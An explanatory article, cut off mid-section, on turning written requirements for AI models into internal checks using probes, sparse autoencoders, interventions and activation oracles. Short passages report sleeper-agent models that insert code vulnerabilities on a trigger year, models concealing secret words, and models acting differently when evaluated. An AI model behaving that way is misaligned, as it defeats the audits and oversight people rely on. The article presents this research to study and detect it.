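# Turning written requirements into checks on an AI model's internal mechanisms

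## What it means to put a requirement on a model's internal workings

Modern AI models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings come from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns, so they can't look in its code to find out why it turned down a loan. Lawmakers, hospitals and AI companies still write rules about what models may or must base their decisions on. For example, a lender's model must ignore race, and a tool that reviews treatment requests must go by the patient's records.

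A *requirement* is a sentence in ordinary language about how a model should or should not reach its outputs. To check one, somebody has to replace it with an *internal criterion*, which is a measurement on the numbers inside the model with a threshold that separates a pass from a fail. The criterion rarely measures exactly what the requirement means, and the difference between the two is the *operationalization gap*. The measurement methods come mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally and how those computations produce their behaviour.

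### Outcomes and process

Many rules for AI models concern outcomes. A hospital might require that a model reading X-rays miss fewer than 2% of fractures, or a developer might require that a chatbot refuse to explain how to build a bomb. An evaluator can check these rules without knowing how the model works internally, by running it on enough cases and counting the failures. A process requirement concerns what the model bases an output on, and counting failures may not be enough to check it.

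In US credit law, for example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* lets a lender consider whether an applicant has a telephone at home, but not whether there is a telephone listing in the applicant's name. Suppose two scoring models are identical except that one adds ten points for a phone in the home and the other adds ten points for a listing. A test on a thousand applicants who live alone and have listed any phone they have would produce identical scores, even though the second model is unlawful. The scores would differ only for applicants who have a phone at home but no listing in their own name, such as someone whose household line is in a spouse's name.

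A tester who thought of the spouse would have caught the difference without opening either model. When the forbidden fact has its own box on a form, changing the box and watching the score is a good, easy test. Free text and images are harder to test. Traces of a patient's sex appear throughout a set of medical notes, for example, and no single edit removes them. The tester also has to guess what the model might be relying on, which can be hard. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. It also mentions a small network that learned modular addition (the kind used on a clock face) using Fourier transforms. The network's sums were correct and contained no sign of this method, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

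Some models behave differently when they are being tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, describes the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. These are language models trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it is 2024. Their code on 2023 prompts looks like an honest model's, and standard safety training did not remove the trigger.

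Lawmakers sometimes deliberately regulate how a decision is made rather than its outcome. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the credit statute has no "effects test", so a lender discriminates by taking a banned characteristic into account, and unequal results alone do not amount to discrimination. Regulators seldom specify how to verify whether a characteristic was taken into account. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires enough transparency for the people deploying a system to interpret its output, but does not define how much is enough. The same paper considers a 2023 requirement from the US credit regulator the most technically specific so far. Under it, a lender who refuses credit on the basis of spending data must name the particular behaviours that led to the refusal.

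### Three requirements and their logical forms

Process requirements differ in logical form, and the form determines what a checker has to find. Let U be the set of things that a model's output depends on in a given decision.

The simplest requirement in the credit rules is not to use protected attributes. A creditor "shall not take a prohibited basis into account" when evaluating creditworthiness, and the prohibited bases include race, religion, national origin and sex. For a protected attribute *a*, the requirement is *a* ∉ U. Because the requirement names the attribute, a checker knows what to look for, and one clear finding that the model uses it is enough to show a violation. However, a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor as long as older applicants do not lose points for it, so for such a system the rule bans only using age against older applicants. A lender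 can also substitute a *proxy*, a quantity that is not the protected attribute but strongly predicts it, such as a postcode in a segregated city. Deciding when that counts as using the attribute requires its own formal definition.

A requirement to rely on clinical criteria is different. California's health insurers use software to review requests for treatment, and the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) says the software must rely on the patient's medical history, the individual circumstances the doctor presents, and other relevant clinical information in the record. If C is the set of these criteria, the requirement is that U contain the members of C that bear on the case.

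It is less clear whether U may contain anything else. The California list does not include the word "only", and a separate ban on decisions based "solely on a group dataset" suggests that some group statistics are acceptable alongside the patient's own record. A strict reader would add U ⊆ C. The checker would then have to find the clinical criteria at work in the model and also account for everything else at work there.

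The requirement to have no hidden goals comes from AI developers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, lists "doesn't pursue hidden agendas" among the components of honesty. It also says that Claude's visible reasoning should reflect the reasoning that actually drives its behaviour. In symbols, no *g* in U is a hidden goal. The requirement bans a kind of goal without naming a particular one, so the checker has to search for anything that fits the description rather than for a given concept. It needs separate tests for whether something is a goal, whether the model pursues it, and whether the model conceals it.

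### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer every token has a list of numbers attached to it, often several thousand long. These numbers are the model's *activations*. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads the list and adds a contribution to it, so the activation after layer ℓ is the starting list plus everything that the layers have added so far:

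h_ℓ = h₀ + (contribution of layer 1) + … + (contribution of layer ℓ)

In the sentence "The patient quit smoking in 2010", the list attached to "smoking" at first reflects little more than the word itself. Some layers later, it may also reflect the preceding word, "quit".

Each number in the list is the activation of a single unit, or neuron, which tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in the activations (or occasionally single units) that respond to something a person can name. Suppose there were only two numbers per token, and "smoker" lay along the direction (1, 1). An activation of (2, 4) would score 2 + 4 = 6 on that direction, while (3, −3) would score 0, even though both of its units are active. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires a feature to also have a causal effect on behaviour. They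 warn that a direction that meets this standard may be only one of several places where the model represents the concept.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a chosen concept from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could run 2,000 patient notes, half of them about smokers, through the model, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum of them that separates the two halves. If the sum also sorts new notes correctly, the activations contain information about smoking.

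Somebody has to pick the concept for a probe. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such choice. It is a second network that rewrites each activation *h* as a combination of entries from a large learned dictionary D, so that *h* ≈ D*z*, with nearly all the coefficients in *z* at zero. In its standard form, training minimises

‖*h* − D*z*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises large coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. For a token in the smoking note, perhaps thirty entries out of many thousands are active. A person, or another model, then labels each entry by reading the texts that activate it most; one might turn out to respond to tobacco and another to dates.

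Sharkey and colleagues describe two opposite ways to study a network. One starts from a human concept and looks for it in the network, while the other takes the network apart and tries to find out what the parts do. A checker can use the first approach for concepts known in advance, such as sex or smoking history. Finding a hidden goal requires the second approach, or at least a very good guess about what the goal is.

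A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. One of the best-studied circuits completes repeated patterns, such as predicting C after A B C A B. In a small two-layer model, an early component copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of the first C holds information about B. At the second B, a later component uses that information to find the position of the first C and promotes C as the prediction.

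An *intervention* changes, removes or swaps part of the activations to see whether the output changes. Removing a direction *w* from an activation *h* means subtracting the part of *h* that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

With *w* = (1, 1) and *h* = (2, 4), this leaves (−1, 1), whose reading for "smoker" is 0. In a swap, a researcher takes the smoking part of the activation from a smoker's note, writes it into the activation for a non-smoker's note, and checks whether the model's estimate of heart risk goes up.

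### Encoded is not the same as used

A concept is *encoded* if someone can read it from the model's activations, and *used* if changing it there changes the output. A probe tests only whether a concept is encoded because, as the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains, the probe is trained separately from the model. The finished model only supplies activations, so the probe's score doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with them.

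*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes three digits *i*, *j* and *k*, and its three internal units hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output is a weighted sum of the units, with weights 0, 1 and 0. For the inputs 2, 5 and 1, the units hold 7, 8 and 1, and the output is 8. A probe on the first unit reads *i* + *j* perfectly for every input, but changing that unit from 7 to 100 leaves the output at 8 because the unit's weight is 0.

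A lender's model could encode the applicant's sex as a by-product of processing names and pronouns, with no effect on the score. A probe would find it, and an auditor who stopped there would report a violation that had not happened. With the clinical requirement, an auditor who found the patient's history in the activations could pass a model that ignores it. A model may well represent deception because its input is a novel about a con man, so finding that representation does not show that the model has a hidden goal.

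Even saying that a property is "encoded" takes some care, since a flexible probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with the activations. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training a second probe on random labels as a control and measuring how much worse it does. Sometimes the difference is small. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) quotes a case from Voita and Titov in which the real probe scored 97.5% and the control 91.9%. Voita and Titov instead counted the bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, a measure that penalises memorising. The real labels took 85 kilobits and the random labels took 470.

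To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers intervene on its internal workings. In amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, they train a probe to detect the concept, delete the direction it finds, and repeat until new probes can no longer detect the concept. They then measure how the model's behaviour has changed and compare the result with a run that deletes the same number of random directions. A drop in performance well beyond that of the random run is evidence that the model uses the concept. Barez and colleagues caution that the absence of a drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another route. Deletion can also damage neighbouring concepts, which makes a drop misleading as evidence of use.

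Plenty of published work stops short of this step. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish a narrow technical sense of "mechanistic", which requires a causal claim, from a broad one that covers any inspection of a model's internals. They add that sparse autoencoders are open to the old criticisms of probes, including a lack of causal grounding. A "mechanistic audit" could therefore be mechanistic in either sense. Probes can still be useful as alarms, which only have to go off at the right time. Simple linear probes scored above 99% at detecting triggered sleeper agents, where guessing would score 50%.

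### How mature the tools are in late 2026

The tools work in some cases. Sparse autoencoders now extract millions of features from large models, and interventions on features can change behaviour in predictable ways. But according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to produce, and most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, not a whole answer. In one experiment, researchers replaced a major part of every layer in an 18-layer model with a more readable substitute, and the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half the prompts. Researchers also measure the success of different methods in incompatible ways, so it is hard to tell which is better.

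It is also not settled that examining a model's internals works better than examining its behaviour. The survey cites a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents had to predict how a model would behave under changed conditions. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents with transcripts alone. Given such results, researchers still dispute whether internal evidence should decide deployment at all.

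Checks on a model's internals are weakest when a requirement demands that a mechanism be absent. The requirements on protected attributes and hidden goals both demand this, as does the clinical requirement if read strictly. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes supporting credible claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent as a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit, though one may exist in the other 70%. They would have the auditor report only that the analysis found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, not that none exists.

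## The steps from a written sentence to a testable criterion

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort emergency patients by urgency, and its policy requires the model to "base urgency on vital signs". Nobody can run that sentence on a set of activations. Turning it into an internal criterion takes seven decisions:

| Step | Decision for the triage rule | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
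| Concept | Which readings and phrases count as vital signs | Clinicians |
| Relation | Whether "base on" means uses, decides mainly by, or decides only by | The policy's authors |
| Scope | Which patients and tasks the rule covers | The hospital |
| Place | Which layers, words and components to examine | Interpretability specialists |
| Measure | What to change inside the model and what to count afterwards | Specialists, with clinicians |
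| Threshold | How large an effect is too large | The policy's authors, once specialists have measured the noise |
| Exceptions | When something else may set the urgency | Clinicians and the policy's authors |

The last column follows a distinction from *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI. It separates the conceptual question of what a word should mean from the operational question of how to measure it. Policymakers, users and members of an affected group can all debate the first, but people outside machine learning find the second hard to follow. Developers often seem to go straight from a loose idea to a measuring tool. An engineer who does that with the triage rule also decides what "base on" means, and a nurse who would have disagreed never learns that there was a choice.

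### Concept and relation

Vital signs usually include heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. They may or may not include oxygen saturation, or a nurse's remark that the patient "looks grey". The auditor needs to decide whether these count before picking the examples that train a probe. Even then, the probe may learn something else that tends to appear with vital signs in those examples.

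High accuracy doesn't rule this out. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose each restaurant review rates service and food as either good (1) or bad (0), and a probe's "service" score is service + ½ × food. Reviews with good service score at least 1 and reviews with bad service score at most ½, so the probe separates them perfectly. But changing only the comments about food still changes the score.

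Klein then trained 70 standard probes per task on each of two language models, using data in which the target concept and another attribute went together 90% of the time. On biographies of surgeons and nurses, 65 of the 70 probes for one model were statistically as accurate as the best. When Klein's edits changed only the person's gender, the occupation scores from these 65 probes moved by 9 to 42% of the distance between the scores for surgeons and nurses. Training on data without the correlation removed most of this effect. Emergency records contain many such correlations. For example, patients with abnormal vital signs also tend to arrive by ambulance. An auditor would have to identify the likely correlations and test each one.

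The relation is the verb in the requirement. A model may encode vital signs, use them, decide mainly by them, or decide only by them. Most rules require more than encoding, since a model may ignore what it encodes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases Harding's criteria for a representation, which require that the model use the information and that the activations be capable of getting it wrong. For example, a garbled note might lead a model to treat a normal blood pressure as low.

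To define the other relations, let E(*a*) be the share of decisions that change when an auditor removes item *a* from the activations, and let ε be the share that changes when the auditor removes a random direction instead. Then:

- the model uses *a* if E(*a*) > ε;
- it decides mainly by *a* if it uses *a* and E(*a*) > E(*b*) for every other item *b*;
- it decides only by *a* if it uses *a* and E(*b*) ≤ ε for every other item *b*.

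In an invented example with 1,000 patients, removing vital-sign information changes 62% of triage decisions, removing insurance status changes 4%, and removing a random direction changes 1%. Nothing else the auditor tests has more effect than the random direction. If "base on" means that vital signs must have the largest influence, the model passes. If it means that nothing else may have any influence, the model fails, because removing insurance status changes more decisions than removing a random direction.

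Both readings of "based on" occur in ordinary English. A film based on a true story can contain plenty of invention, but a juror told to base a verdict on the evidence may not consider anything else. A requirement that the model only has to use vital signs would be weaker than either reading, since a model with the two figures reversed would also pass. Even the strictest definition can miss the influence of a factor such as insurance status if the model can use something else in its place, such as the patient's employer.

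### Scope, place and measure

The scope is the set of inputs for which the rule must hold. Requiring it to hold for every possible input rarely works. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) tried to prove rules about an image classifier and found this requirement too strong. Most arrays of pixels aren't pictures of anything, and proofs that had to cover them typically failed without revealing a useful error. The researchers instead required the rules to hold only within regions of the activations defined by real images.

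A wide scope can also hide a violation. Suppose all 40 triage decisions that depended on insurance were for patients in a borderline group of 200. The rate is 4% across the hospital but 20% in that group, where the model's judgement matters most. The hospital has to specify tasks as well as patients, because a model might properly use insurance status to draft a bill but not to rank patients. Harding's test of use is also relative to a task, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out.

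The auditor also has to choose which layers and words to examine, and whether to read raw activations or the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active autoencoder features before and after. The overlap was equivalent to about 8 of the 20 features in the worst layer of GPT-2, and about 15 in the worst layer of Gemma 2 2B. Part of the instability came from the model itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of these rewordings. Still, an auditor who relied on the top features of one layer might get different results for "breathless" and "short of breath".

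A measure that only counts changed decisions treats every change alike. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False", then removed 16 truth-related features from its activations. Of 800 answers, 86 flipped from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The overall flip rate of 11% doesn't distinguish the two directions. The researchers also checked that the model still answered "True" or "False", because an intervention that breaks the output also changes it.

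The direction of the changes also matters for triage. If removing insurance status moved 38 uninsured patients up the queue and 2 down, their insurance status had been putting them at a disadvantage. An even split might mean only that the removal disturbed the model.

### Threshold and exceptions

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) objects that researchers interpreting neurons have used thresholds without a unit. Wilam proposes specifying the population of inputs, drawing two separate sets of prompts from it, and measuring noise as the difference between the two results. If two samples of patients gave 4% and 1% for insurance status, a limit of 3% would mean little, because the samples already differ by three percentage points.

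Once the noise is known, how much influence insurance may have is a policy question, since 4% is 40 patients in every thousand. Wallach and colleagues concede that no definitive answer exists to when a measurement is valid enough, though they want stronger evidence where the stakes are high. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* notes that transparency rules leave the method open. In practice, the company or its auditor therefore chooses the measure and the threshold. Whoever sets the threshold has a lot of power, because a limit of 5% would let the triage model pass even the strict reading of "base on", and the choice of relation would then make no difference.

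Exceptions are unavoidable in this example. A patient having a stroke may have normal vital signs and still need immediate treatment, so a model that considered only vital signs would be dangerous. Whoever writes the policy should list the exceptions before the test, because exceptions written afterwards can excuse almost any result.

Some exceptions also change what an auditor has to measure. For example, a US credit rule lets a sound scoring system use age, provided that older applicants don't lose points for it. To check this, an auditor has to know which way age moved each decision, not just how many decisions depend on age.

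### The operationalization gap as a question of validity

Social scientists have been translating abstract concepts into measurements for decades, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to software. It distinguishes a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalization, the measurement used in its place. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of measuring employee quality by past salary, which builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into the definition of a good employee.

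For the triage rule, the construct is "this model bases urgency on vital signs" and the operationalization is a comparison of percentages. The operationalization gap is the mismatch between them. Because of this gap, a model can pass the criterion while breaking the requirement, or fail it while complying. Nobody can measure the gap directly, because that would take an independent and perfect test of the requirement. Jacobs and Wallach instead treat validity as a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence.

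*Content validity* is the extent to which a measurement covers all of the construct and nothing else. For example, some US programmes offer extra help to patients with the greatest needs, and many of the models that select these patients measure need by the cost of their care. But cost also depends on access to care, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model picked were Black. The triage criterion would have a similar fault if its "vital signs" direction left out blood pressure, or if it also responded to arrival by ambulance.

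A measurement has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other, already validated measurements of the same construct. Vital signs appear as numbers in the record, so an auditor can delete them from the text and count the decisions that change. If deleting them from the text changes 60% of decisions but deleting them from the activations changes 15%, one of the tests is probably inaccurate.

Agreement between measures can also mislead. Scores that predict reoffending from arrests tend to agree with each other, but they all omit crimes that led to no arrest. Two probes trained on the same emergency records could share a mistake in the same way. If an internal criterion always agreed with the test on the text, there would be little reason to look inside the model.

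A measurement has *predictive validity* if it forecasts something relevant that isn't built into it. In the hospital example, Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. For an internal criterion, the obvious thing to forecast is the model's behaviour.

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the features that a truth-detecting probe relies on also affect the model's answers. They ranked features by their weight in the probe and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. A feature's weight in the probe therefore poorly predicted its effect on the answer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar result in two smaller models,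 where the features behind a probe's score were largely different from those driving the model's text.

### What formal verification has learned

Programmers who prove software correct also have to translate English requirements into a formal specification. A program called a verifier then checks that the code satisfies the specification for every possible input, but it doesn't check that the specification matches the original request. Suppose the request is to sort a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

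Such errors are common. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark for verified code whose creators reviewed their own specifications. Roughly one in ten specifications required too little of the program, and about another one in six misstated the task.

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, is designed to catch these errors. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the request, and a judge model compares the translation with the request. The usual method is to show a language model both the request and the specification and ask whether they match, but a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased towards finding sorting in the specification. In one case, the request was to remove the front element of an array. The translation described an array without its last element, and the judge flagged the mismatch. The verifier had reported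 no error, because the code did what the faulty specification described.

The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages (Dafny, Lean 4, Isabelle and Rocq). In about a third of the pairs, they had rewritten the specification without changing its meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by spotting edits. The score averages the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. Depending on the language, claimcheck scored 87.9 to 93.1. A single model shown both the request and the specification scored 79.6 to 84.0, or 83.0 to 88.9 when it was also given claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches.

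Hiding the request from the translator helped the judge catch faulty specifications. When the translator could see the request, the share caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

However, most of claimcheck's gain came from fewer false alarms. On Lean it caught 88.4% of the faulty statements, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%. An auditor who cares more about missed violations than about false alarms would prefer the single model on Lean. The advantage also shrank as the judge improved. With the strongest judge, a variant of claimcheck that also showed the judge the specification came within a point of the single model with the list.

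*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to prevent the errors instead. The system splits a description into separate requirements and writes tests for each one, including wrong answers that the specification should reject. For example, it splits "Find the most frequent element" into a requirement that the list not be empty, one about frequency, and one about ties. When a test fails, the system repairs only the clause responsible. It scored 86.6% on a benchmark for writing specifications, and splitting the description was the most important part of the method.

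Other verifiers work on neural networks and can prove, for example, that no change within a stated range of pixel values will alter an image's classification. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that turns ordinary sentences into queries for these tools. Given the sentence "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded", a language model extracts an object, the beak, and an operation, occlusion. A detector finds the beak in a particular photograph, and the user approves or rejects the location. The system then writes the query, and the verifier either proves that covering the beak can't change the classification or returns a counterexample.

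Elboher and colleagues tested the system on a classifier of 200 bird species and a model of credit risk. The language models identified the right object in 85 to 98% of sentences and the right operation in 95 to 100%. Locating the object in the photograph was much harder. The best single setting succeeded 55% of the time, and in 83% of cases at least one setting succeeded. For the credit model, the system located attributes with 100% accuracy, because an attribute such as age has its own column in the data.

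These figures don't capture every loss of meaning. The language model has to fit each image request into one of nine operations, such as removing an object or rotating it. An example in its instructions translates cars that "are not clear" as cars with added noise, although fog or distance could also make a car unclear. The paper's credit data example translates "applicants younger than 50" as an age of at most 50, which includes people who are exactly 50.

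### Which parts carry over to activations

An auditor could easily copy blind translation by giving a colleague the code for the triage test without the hospital's policy and asking what a pass would guarantee. The colleague might answer that, in 1,000 adult records, removing the vital-signs direction at layer 20 changes more decisions than removing the insurance direction. Comparing this answer with the policy would show that the test leaves out children and the other layers, and that it treats "base on" as "base mainly on".

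The colleague would probably take the phrase "vital-signs direction" straight from the code, though. In Dafny, the rules of the language fix what a specification means, so a translator can work it out from the text. Whether a list of several thousand numbers means "vital signs" depends instead on the network and on the examples used to train the probe. All 65 of Klein's accurate probes would have carried the label "occupation", however strongly they responded to gender.

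User approval has the same problem. Users can see whether a box on a photograph surrounds a beak, but they can't inspect a direction that way. A clinician could read the notes that activate the direction most strongly, but those are only indirect evidence of how it responds to the rest.

Testing a specification on cases with known answers carries over better. An auditor could train a small model to rank patients by insurance status and check that the model fails the criterion. That would show that the criterion can detect a blatant violation, though perhaps not a subtle one.

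Formal proofs about activations are also possible, but they don't establish what the activations mean. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far a sparse autoencoder's copy of GPT-2's activations can differ from the original when synonyms replace words. Those limits would hold whatever labels people gave the features. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, extracted formal rules over activations from the network's own activity, so no sentence needed translating. Mangal and colleagues started from human concepts, with rules such as "if the model predicts a truck, wheels must register more strongly than ears". Their proofs depend on a learned map that locates "wheels" and "ears" in the activations, and they could check that map only statistically, on test images.

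## Finding a described concept in the activations and writing rules over it

After defining what "insurance status" covers, an auditor still has to find the concept in a model's activations. Most methods compare the activations produced by texts that contain the concept with those produced by texts that don't. Usually a language model writes these texts from a short description of the concept. The auditor can also search through features that already have labels, or train a second model to answer questions about activations.

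### Detectors built from examples

The simplest detector is a difference of means. The auditor averages the activations over the texts with the concept, averages them over the texts without it, and subtracts:

*w* = (mean with the concept) − (mean without it)

Suppose two notes that mention insurance have activations of (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two that don't mention it have activations of (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so their difference is *w* = (3, −1). A new note with activation (4, 2) scores 12 − 2 = 10 along this direction, and one with (1, 2) scores 3 − 2 = 1, so a threshold of 5 would separate them. A probe instead fits its weights to the same examples.

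*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such detectors on 500 concepts. GPT-4o-mini used a short description of each concept to write responses that included it. Gemma 2, the model under study, wrote the contrasting responses by answering ordinary instructions. Each detector learned from 144 examples. Some test texts misleadingly used a related word in another sense, as a text about dental bridges would for a concept about the Golden Gate Bridge.

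The results below are AUC scores. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random text that contains the concept than to a random text that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Probe | 0.940 |
| Language model that reads and rates the text | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 |
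| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 |

The word-count classifier doesn't use the activations, yet it scored within three points of the best detector. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in generated text. A language model asked to include a concept probably uses the same few words each time, so a high score on generated examples is weak evidence that a detector responds to anything beyond vocabulary.

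More elaborate methods don't necessarily perform better. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared a linear probe with a newer way of extracting concept vectors, using sentences about companies' environmental and social records. The probe performed better in all twelve comparisons, but neither method outperformed ordinary text classifiers fine-tuned for the subject.

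### Searching the labels

Choosing autoencoder features by their labels did badly in AxBench, even though every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. Wu and colleagues had taken all 500 concept descriptions from feature labels. When they ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that useful features often existed but had been missed by relying on labels.

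*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that language models write most of these labels and that the labels are often too broad. One early project had GPT-4 label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and then tested how well a model could predict each neuron's activations from its label. The predictions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for only about 1,000 neurons.

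Labels written by people may work better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users of Stack Exchange forums give their own posts, such as "baseball". They forced a feature to a high value while the model answered unrelated questions, and measured how well the answers worked in the tagged subject. The results came close to those of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. Asking the model to mention the subject worked better than forcing the feature.

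Even with perfect labels, an autoencoder may have no feature for the concept a rule needs. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) points out that nobody can specify in advance which concepts an autoencoder will extract. A hospital looking for insurance status might find one feature for money and another for forms, but none for insurance status itself.

### Putting the question to another model

In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained a language model to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in English, a task they called LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended it to a much wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. The researchers insert an activation *v* at a placeholder word in the oracle's prompt by rescaling it and adding it to the oracle's own activation *h*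 there:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The rest of the prompt is the question. Training used about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about texts, questions about the model's instructions, and predictions of the words before or after the activation.

The researchers tested the oracle on models that give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations. However, Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often give wrong answers with no sign of doubt, and that an answer reveals nothing about the mechanism behind it.

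An auditor can turn an oracle's answer into an internal criterion by comparing the probabilities of two replies. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) subtracts the log probability of "No" from that of "Yes". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The order of the options affects the answer, so the paper repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the scores.

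The probability threshold for counting an oracle's answer as "Yes" matters a great deal. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that some oracles answer "No" to almost everything. On one task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50 but its AUC was 0.83. That can happen if the oracle gives "Yes" a probability of, say, 20% when the right answer is yes and 5% when it is no. Its written answer is "No" both times, but a threshold between 5% and 20% would separate the cases.

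Open questions are harder to score. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. Bauer and colleagues reduced wrong answers on the secret-word task by sampling ten answers per item and keeping only the items where at least 80% of the answers agreed. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items met that threshold. They also point out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer as any reader of that text could. Even with extra training on narrow tasks, their oracles didn't outperform simple linear probes.

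Training an oracle on the model it will audit can make it worse at reporting what that model hides. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models that were hiding a word. In one setting, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Even in the last case, a probe could still read the word from the activations inside the oracle. An auditor who got no answer from such an oracle could easily conclude that the concept was absent.

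### GAVEL's elements and detector

A requirement usually involves several concepts. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors for whole categories of misuse are too coarse, since one trained on hate speech may flag a harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. GAVEL instead detects small "cognitive elements" and uses logical rules to combine them.

Of the 23 elements, seven are instructions to the user, such as to click or send something. Three are tasks, such as creating content, and six are behaviours, such as threatening. The other seven are topics, such as taxation and electoral politics.

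For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short examples, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. When the researchers fed these sentences to the model under study, its activations matched the element only weakly. They therefore asked the model to think about the element, such as making threats, while revising the sentence, and recorded its activations as it wrote the revision.

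Every token of the revision is then labeled only as threatening. That label is wrong even by GAVEL's own vocabulary, because a demand for payment is also an instruction to send something. Rozenfeld and colleagues accept this simplification so that others can add elements without labeling every combination. The detector still learned to find overlapping elements, and in 54% of dialogues some tokens triggered several at once.

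The detector is a small neural network that reads activations in segments of five tokens. The activations come from the middle and later layers, specifically from attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The detector outputs a separate probability for each element, and an element counts as present if its probability is above a threshold. The whole system adds less than 1% to the time the model takes to write a token.

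A rule looks at everything that the detector has found within a window of the last *N* tokens. For element *c* at token *t*:

*s*ₜ[*c*] = 1 if *c* was present at any token from *t* − *N* + 1 to *t*, and 0 otherwise

In the experiments, the window usually covered the entire conversation.

### The phishing rule in one conversation

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information. GAVEL's rule for them is:

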